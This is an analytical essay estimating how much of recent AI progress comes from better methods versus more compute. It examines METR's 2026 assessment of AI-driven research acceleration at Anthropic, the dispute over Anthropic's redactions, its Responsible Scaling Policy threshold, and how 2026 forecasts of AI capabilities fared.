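*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and a different team, gives the standard early estimate, based on hundreds of older models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it found that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while training compute grew about ten-millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for 38% of the combined growth and compute for 62%.

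MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the paper's yearly rate at about threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other similar estimates, including a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

More recent estimates are higher and disagree more. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Ho found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess was 10-fold, and he gave an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that range implies that methods' share is between 33% and 73%.

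MIRI, an AI safety organisation, measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, and got 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. Developers who are catching up can train on the output of stronger models, which reduces the compute they need. MIRI's figure is therefore useful for predicting how soon others could reproduce a dangerous capability, but not for explaining what is driving progress in the best models.

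### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the methods behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and removed later improvements one at a time to see how much more compute the model needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

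They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Epoch AI puts the advantage at 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, so it grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the measured efficiency gain over an LSTM grows 1.8-fold a year (4.1^0.42), even if nobody discovers anything new after the Transformer. If the baseline were an early Transformer instead, there would be no measured gain from better methods over the same period.

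Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from switching to Transformers and finding a better way to divide compute between larger models and more training text. The benefits of both changes depend on the amount of compute. If this is right, much of the growth attributed to better methods would not have happened without the growth in compute.

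However, their largest LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, and they extrapolate the results to about 10²³. Scale also can't explain gains made without much growth in training compute. Ho notes in the same Epoch post that capabilities had improved in this way over the previous year, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capability in recent years. In a rare disclosure of a leading developer's training compute, he also said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them far fewer, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders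 generally overestimate the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

If researchers overestimate the growth in compute, they underestimate the contribution of methods, because they calculate efficiency (A) from the growth that compute can't explain. Suppose they estimate that a company's training compute grew 4.1-fold a year from 2024 to 2026 and its efficiency grew sixfold a year, but their compute figure for 2026 is three times too high. If the 2024 figure is right, compute really grew only 2.4-fold a year. Correcting the error doesn't change the models' capability, so effective compute stays the same and efficiency must have grown 10.4-fold a year. Methods' share of the growth rises from 56% to 73%. If the compute figures were three times too high in both years, correcting them wouldn't change the growth rates or shares.

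Training compute could have kept growing under a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic told Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February of that year, was not a 10²⁶-operation model. If it used 10²⁵ operations, Anthropic could have increased its training compute 4.1-fold a year and still not reached 10²⁶ until October 2026. The ceiling alone therefore doesn't establish Kaplan's claim about methods, although he is much better placed to judge than outsiders. His claim is also close to an outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to methods.

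Anthropic may not be typical. McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do. Both he and Kaplan still regard compute as essential to AI research.

### Why the shares are hard to pin down

Compute and methods have improved together, so we can't separate their effects using a chart of capability over time. If every developer's compute grows 4.1-fold a year and capability rises by 0.55 units, we could assume that each unit of log compute adds 0.1 units of capability, in which case compute explains about a quarter of the rise, or that it adds 0.3 units, in which case compute explains about three quarters. Both assumptions fit the chart perfectly. Ho and colleagues used the Llama families to get around this problem, but their estimate for the whole field therefore depends on 12 models from one company.

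Comparing different companies' models in the same year doesn't solve the problem, because companies with more compute may also have better methods. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could badly distort the estimate, and Ho accepts that progress might be up to nine times slower than his paper found.

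Researchers also use compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assumed for one calculation that only a tenth of OpenAI's compute went into training runs. If the rest helps researchers find better methods, part of the growth in A comes from compute. Growth accounting can still divide up past progress, but the 44% attributed to compute is not the amount of progress we would lose if compute stopped growing.

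Better data also counts as better methods. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If methods become ten times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in network design explain a gain that large, and suspects that most of it came from data.

For example, developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the original model, BERT, using 3% of the training compute. That looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency if we ignore the compute that went into BERT. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that official definitions of training compute often leave out distillation, artificially generated data and training in reasoning.

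### The 2024 speed-up as a test

Capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, which gives us a chance to test the explanations. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units in April 2024. This is weak evidence on its own, because their method detected a speed-up in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

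Epoch AI later fitted eight kinds of trend, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of capability. Epoch fitted each trend to the earlier data, then checked how well it predicted the following six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML, best.

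Several accelerating curves fit almost as well, so we can't tell from the data whether progress moved to a faster steady rate or was still speeding up. The jump may explain why some analyses date the change to April, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. A fitted line that can change slope but can't jump has to steepen early to reach the points after the jump.

Bigger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text, are an unlikely cause. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of their errors in predicting unseen text. Kaplan compared these figures with the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

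| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher, which is about a year and a half of progress at the index's recent rate. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored 12 points below o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

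OpenAI also made GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that the company focused on training a smaller model further. A shortage of chips was part of the reason, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Continuing that pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ operations and tied up at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips.

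The remaining candidates are reinforcement learning that trained models to reason, more compute while answering, and a focus on tasks that a computer can check. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. But reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, and Epoch notes that the two changes arrived within a few months of each other. They probably also depend on each other, since a model has to learn to use a long answer well.

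Progress on WeirdML has not sped up, even though a model can presumably still reason at length before each attempt. This fits better with training that improved particular skills, mostly ones with checkable answers, than with longer answers alone. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks therefore looks like the best explanation, with compute at answer time adding to its effect, but WeirdML's short record makes this tentative.

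This complicates the accounting because C includes only training compute. If a model does better because it uses 100 times as much compute on each answer, the gain counts as better methods in the formula. Some of the apparent improvement in methods since 2024 is therefore due to compute that C leaves out.

The explanation for 2024 may not apply to 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz reports a concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.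 He thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. If the change is real, pretraining has become a major source of progress again.

### What happens if compute growth slows

Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world total has grown by taking a larger share of that total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the biggest developers together still use less than half of the world's AI compute. Within a few years, their share could be so large that their compute can grow only as fast as chip production does.

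Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon Y depends on effective compute, and a 1% increase in effective compute raises it by γ%. They estimated γ from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and got 0.454. Methods improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute X:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) X^λ

The number λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to X^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so methods grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at rate g, then

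growth rate of Y = γ (1 + λ/β) g

Whitfill and colleagues quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, g is 1.41, and the horizon's growth rate is 0.454 × 1.95 × 1.41, or 1.25. At that rate the horizon doubles every 6.7 months, close to the seven months METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

In this model, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers as well as experiments, the horizon's growth rate still fell by about 45%. They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They projected a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the trend implied. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown.

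Other explanations of progress predict a much milder effect. The table starts from METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, with compute growing 4.1-fold a year and methods improving sixfold. It assumes that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of effective compute. Halving compute's growth rate means reducing it from 4.1-fold to 2.0-fold a year.

| What improves methods | Doubling time if compute growth halves | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
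|---|---|---|
| Ideas that don't depend on compute | 4.6 months | 6.4 months |
| Mostly larger scale (88% of the gains) | 6.7 months | 4.5 years |
| Experiments, in proportion to compute | 7.2 months | Growth fades out |

Methods account for 56% of past progress in all three rows. Two forecasters could therefore agree on that share and still disagree about whether progress would continue without more compute.

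Recent data are hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' model. Compute would have to grow more than 15-fold a year for the model to explain the change from a seven-month doubling time to 3.6 months through compute alone, but Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the physical compute for developing AI grew only about threefold. The return on compute may have changed when developers adopted reinforcement learning, or progress may depend less on compute than the model assumes. The model also assumes there is no feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, although METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the recent acceleration there to AI's own work.

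A slowdown in 2028 might also come too late to delay some milestones. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, it will reach 167 hours, or one month of work, around September 2027. Which row of the table is right makes little difference to forecasts that end by then, but it could change the date by years for horizons of a year or more, or for high success rates.

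## METR's inquiry at Anthropic: whether AI is speeding up AI research

Growth accounting can attribute much of the progress in AI to better methods, but it doesn't show whether people or AI systems found those methods. If AI does a growing share of the research, each better model helps produce the next one sooner, and forecasts that extend past trends will underestimate the pace of progress. In autumn 2026, METR tried to establish how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, using internal data that outsiders almost never see.

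METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, whatever the cause. This figure is easy to confuse with AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which AI assistance raises the pace of AI research and development. That factor is probably lower, because METR doesn't think AI was the only cause of the faster improvement.

### What METR saw

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees. Its data, in a list Mowshowitz reproduces, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and the efficiency of Anthropic's methods, headcounts, staff surveys, and counts of code written.

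Anthropic declined a few requests for data, and the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

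METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can examine the argument based on benchmark scores but have to trust METR on most of the rest.

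### The factor of 1.9

The benchmark argument uses Anthropic's index, the AECI. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more agentic and coding tasks than Epoch's index, which depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. Unreleased models are dated from when most Anthropic employees could use them, which puts them on the same timeline as released models.

METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

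That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Epoch's index has the same weakness. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that almost every version of METR's analysis still gave a factor of around two. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The extremes therefore deserve less weight, but they can't be ruled out by how well they fit the data.

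Three of the unreleased models that affected METR's estimate finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had published a factor of 1.7 in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

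These models are also relevant to an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord, which Rodriguez considers the strongest so far. Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he gets a factor of about 1.4. In the example above, a jump of seven points would produce that result, because the remaining 20 points are 1.4 times the old rate. A forecaster who extends the steeper line assumes the jump will happen again every year. Gaining another 20 points would take 17 months at the old rate, 12 months at Ord's and 9 months at METR's.

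Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion and were only the part of the evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted. That may be true, but readers would have to accept evidence they can't see.

After considering all the evidence, including what was redacted, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Most of the team agreed with this judgement, which applies only to well-specified tasks.

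### Explanations other than AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It saw Anthropic's figures for many areas of training, so it was in a good position to judge. Kaplan's later statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations gives this some support. METR's finding doesn't resolve Ord's objection, though, because a company can increase its compute in large steps without changing the average growth rate, and its scores will look unusually good just after a step.

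The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Rodriguez suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than theirs. Bot Mutiny describes the first possibility differently, as the index having understated Anthropic's earlier models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

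We can make our own rough check with Epoch's public index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. Anthropic's public models therefore improved by 14 points a year in the first period and about 25 a year in the second, or 1.8 times as fast. If Fable 5.2's score were off by three points, that ratio would be about 1.6 or 2.

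Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153 in November 2025, so Anthropic gained about 3 of its 24 points by catching up. The other 21 points are still 1.5 times Epoch's trend of 14 points a year for the best models. By this measure, catching up explains some, but not most, of the acceleration.

A slow baseline would also exaggerate the factor. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If its normal rate was a quarter higher than METR measured, the factor would be 1.5 instead of 1.9. Epoch's index shows little sign of a slow period after June 2024, since Anthropic's 14 points a year matched the general trend. But METR's baseline starts earlier and uses a different index, so this is only weak evidence against a slow baseline.

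The AECI's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and they concentrate on tasks with checkable answers. Progress on less clearly defined work may have sped up less. But METR has seen signs that growth in the AECI sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where AI's scores haven't started rising much faster even though it is now solving Millennium Prize Problems, some of the most famous open problems in the field.

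More staff and more money could have sped up research too. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic could afford to hire because its revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR had the headcount data, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of AI's share, so outsiders can't check how well METR excluded these causes. Money also buys computing power for experiments, and in its public statement METR confidently ruled out only faster growth in training compute.

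Another possibility is that progress became easier. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks part of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning, which produced more progress for the same research effort. He adds that something must explain the faster progress, so anyone who doubts AI's contribution should conclude that research effort has become more productive than they thought.

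### AI's share of the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, while other causes played a large part in late 2025. It calls this estimate substantially uncertain.

The timing fits, since the scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. Researchers told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Rodriguez reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in the year and about a quarter by August, with human supervision. Newer models also look more useful for research. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers,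 compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

This is good evidence that AI helps, but much weaker evidence that it accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR also found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Anthropic had given a different account a few months earlier. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Kwa quotes the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, in which Anthropic said the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a doubling and came in engineering rather than research judgement. Both accounts may be right, because much of the research behind a model announced in April probably dates from late 2025 or before, and METR also thinks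 other causes mattered more in that period.

An 80% share can mean two things. If the contributions add, AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would raise the pace by a factor of 1.72. If they multiply, AI's factor is 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, and the other causes supply a factor of 1.14. The estimate of AI's effect depends much more on the overall acceleration than on which method is used.

| Overall acceleration | AI alone, if contributions add | AI alone, if they multiply |
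|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

If METR's central estimates are right, AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic is therefore probably closer to 1.7x than 2x. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, the overall acceleration would have to be at least 2.25x for AI alone to double the pace.

### From one researcher's output to a company's progress

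Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Employees voted with emoji in informal Slack polls in October, and on average they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Its developer trials had shown how badly people can misjudge their own speed. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample, its framing, and the company's mistake of counting a missing answer as a no. Even if everyone at Anthropic had become 12 times as productive, its models would not improve 12 times as fast, because research also depends on computing power.

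Kwa tried to estimate individual uplift without asking people. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it called this almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI hadn't helped with the other half. In the simplest version of his model, research output is

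Y = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the output.

The result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code. The time they save on coding goes into other work, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, at about four times the old speed, and the uplift is 3.07.

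Kwa is less sure that a line of code is worth as much as before. A rough estimate from METR's first developer trial is that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing. If so, useful code has risen only 4.4-fold and the uplift is about two. Researchers may also write code that contributes little, because it is now easy or fun to produce. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, his simplest model would give 3.2 instead of 2.83.

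Getting from researchers' output to overall progress takes two more steps. Kwa quotes a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who suggests that the speed of research is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a fourfold gain in labour, in this sense, would be as useful as having employees do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing a gain that large.

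With the same compute, four times as much labour makes research 4^0.55, or 2.14, times as fast. But faster research speeds up only the part of progress that comes from better methods, while training compute continues to grow as before. If methods account for two thirds of progress, overall progress is 1/3 + 2/3 × 2.14, or about 1.75, times as fast. If they account for 56%, as in the earlier growth accounting, it is 1.64 times as fast.

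| Estimate of individual uplift | Gain in labour | Speed of research | Overall, methods 56% of progress | Overall, methods two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.37 | 1.44 |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 4 | 2.14 | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 | 3.92 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

A labour gain of about four would be enough to explain AI's share of METR's central estimate. The staff could therefore be exaggerating threefold without contradicting METR. Kwa's figure of 2.5 is too low to explain that share, but it covers only coding and predates the newest models.

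The same steps weaken the case for hiring as the main cause. Hiring alone could explain the factor of 1.9 only if it had given Anthropic about five times the research labour that its previous growth would have provided, and large teams rarely work as efficiently as small ones.

They also support METR's view that AI wasn't the main cause in late 2025. By Kwa's figures, Anthropic's code output per person in the last quarter of that year was 2.5 times the old level, which implies that progress overall sped up by a factor of less than 1.2. If progress had already nearly doubled by then, other causes must have caused most of the increase and then faded as AI's contribution grew, which would be quite a coincidence. I think a gradual acceleration, or an initial jump of the kind Ord describes, is more likely than a sudden change to a steady new rate.

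Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that AI must be helping researchers much more than this. She took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the unredacted report. She gives labour and experimental compute equal weight and finds that doubling overall progress would require a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. She estimates that the current gain in labour is perhaps tenfold, but says it could be much higher or lower.

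Cotra notes that this is close to the staff's twelvefold estimate. I give that agreement little weight because her range is wide and the polls are unreliable. Her point about easier ideas matters more for forecasts. If she is right, AI assistance that stayed at its present level would provide only a temporary boost. For progress to remain at twice the old rate, AI would have to become steadily more useful to researchers, or other inputs would have to grow faster. METR saw no sign that limits on methods, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the inquiry.

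### The dispute over redactions

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions the day METR published its assessment. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

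His argument is reasonable for details of particular methods but weaker for summary figures, such as the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. From those, a competitor could learn how well Anthropic was doing but much less about how to copy it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to control what investors and competitors learned. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

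One alternative is to limit what a company may redact. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems under a separate arrangement, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Mowshowitz supports a stronger measure, having Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

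### Anthropic's own threshold

The difference between a speedup slightly below two and one slightly above it has practical consequences. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra summarises this threshold as progress that is, or that Anthropic expects to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its internal AI development more closely.

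In its public risk report of August 2026, which covers the period up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

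Describing 1.97 as "less than two" is accurate but misleading when the uncertainty is this large. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

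Cotra believes that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the time METR published its assessment. By her summary of the policy, AI doesn't have to account for the whole doubling, so an 80% share could still be enough. The choice of baseline could matter more. METR compared recent progress with the rate over a whole earlier period, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was higher, the speedup would be smaller.

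Anthropic's position changed within weeks. In early November it told prospective investors that it might be about to reach the threshold, and McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis. According to Rodriguez, a later filing for the share sale states that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Rodriguez adds that the company hasn't said what it will do in response, only that it is evaluating the implications.

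## Forecasts for 2026 set against what was measured

Anthropic's threshold covers both measured and expected progress, so a forecast can change the precautions the company takes. With 2026 almost over, we can check earlier forecasts for the year. Four sets are specific enough to score, at least in part: Ajeya Cotra's, a poll of METR's staff, a statistical forecast by the safety group Apollo Research, and American businesses' predictions about their own use of AI.

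### Cotra's forecasts

In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the last day of the year. The ranges in the table run from her 20th to her 80th percentile.

| Quantity | Median | Range | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 24 h | 15 to about 40 h | 27 h, on new tasks |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | none given | 174 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $110 billion | $60 to $300 billion | $68 billion for Anthropic alone, at its third-quarter rate |

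The forecaster's median for the time horizon was 24 hours, close to the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. The seven-month doubling time had implied slightly less than 20 hours, which the forecaster raised to 24 because recent progress looked faster.

By March she thought this was far too low. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours and could, at least some of the time, solve 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. She no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the true horizon on tasks like METR's would be over 100 hours by then.

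Taken literally, the November result favours the January forecast, because a model with a 27-hour horizon fails almost half of 24-hour tasks. But METR had changed its tasks by then. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, working back from 27 hours gives February's best model a horizon of about 4.8 hours on the new tasks, whereas METR measured 12 hours on the old ones. The 12-hour estimate may have been too high, since its interval went down to 5 hours. Or the new tasks may give shorter horizons, in which case 27 hours on them is equivalent to about 68 on the old ones.

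The Epoch index gives a higher figure. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 24 points more than GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. If every five points represent a doubling of the time horizon, its horizon on the old tasks would be between 100 and 150 hours. Cotra's March guess could therefore be about right or almost four times too high. METR can't use the old tasks to find out which, because they don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

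Her forecast for the index was five points too low, which is about four months of progress. Her revenue forecast is probably too low as well. If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, it will reach about $9.5 billion in December. That is an annual rate of $114 billion, which is more than her median for all three companies.

Cotra also listed five things AI probably still couldn't do by the end of the year, and expected to be wrong about one of them. The list included writing, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In November, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge's part in the proof makes "from scratch" debatable, but Cotra's forecast clearly underestimated AI's mathematical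 ability.

She gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. She defined full automation as the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. We can be fairly sure this hasn't happened, since OpenAI still describes humans as a core part of its research. But this is only weak evidence against her forecast, because she gave a 90% chance that it wouldn't happen.

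Nuño Sempere explains in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* how this can reward the wrong forecasters. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, it takes 50 years on average to happen, and until then people who put the chance at zero have the better record. Cotra's definition is also hard to test, because no company will fire its researchers to find out whether it applies.

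### The METR staff poll

Late in 2025, when the longest measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR employee asked colleagues to predict the longest horizon by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32. Only 12 people answered the first question and 10 the second. Their answers imply a median slightly above 20 hours, while the seven-month doubling time would have given about 10.

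We can score these answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the horizon is 27 hours, the staff score 0.10 on the first question and 0.08 on the second, for an average of 0.09, which is quite good. If we convert 27 hours to 68 on the old tasks, the horizon has passed 32 hours. Their score on the second question then rises to 0.50 and their average to 0.30, which is worse than always saying 50%.

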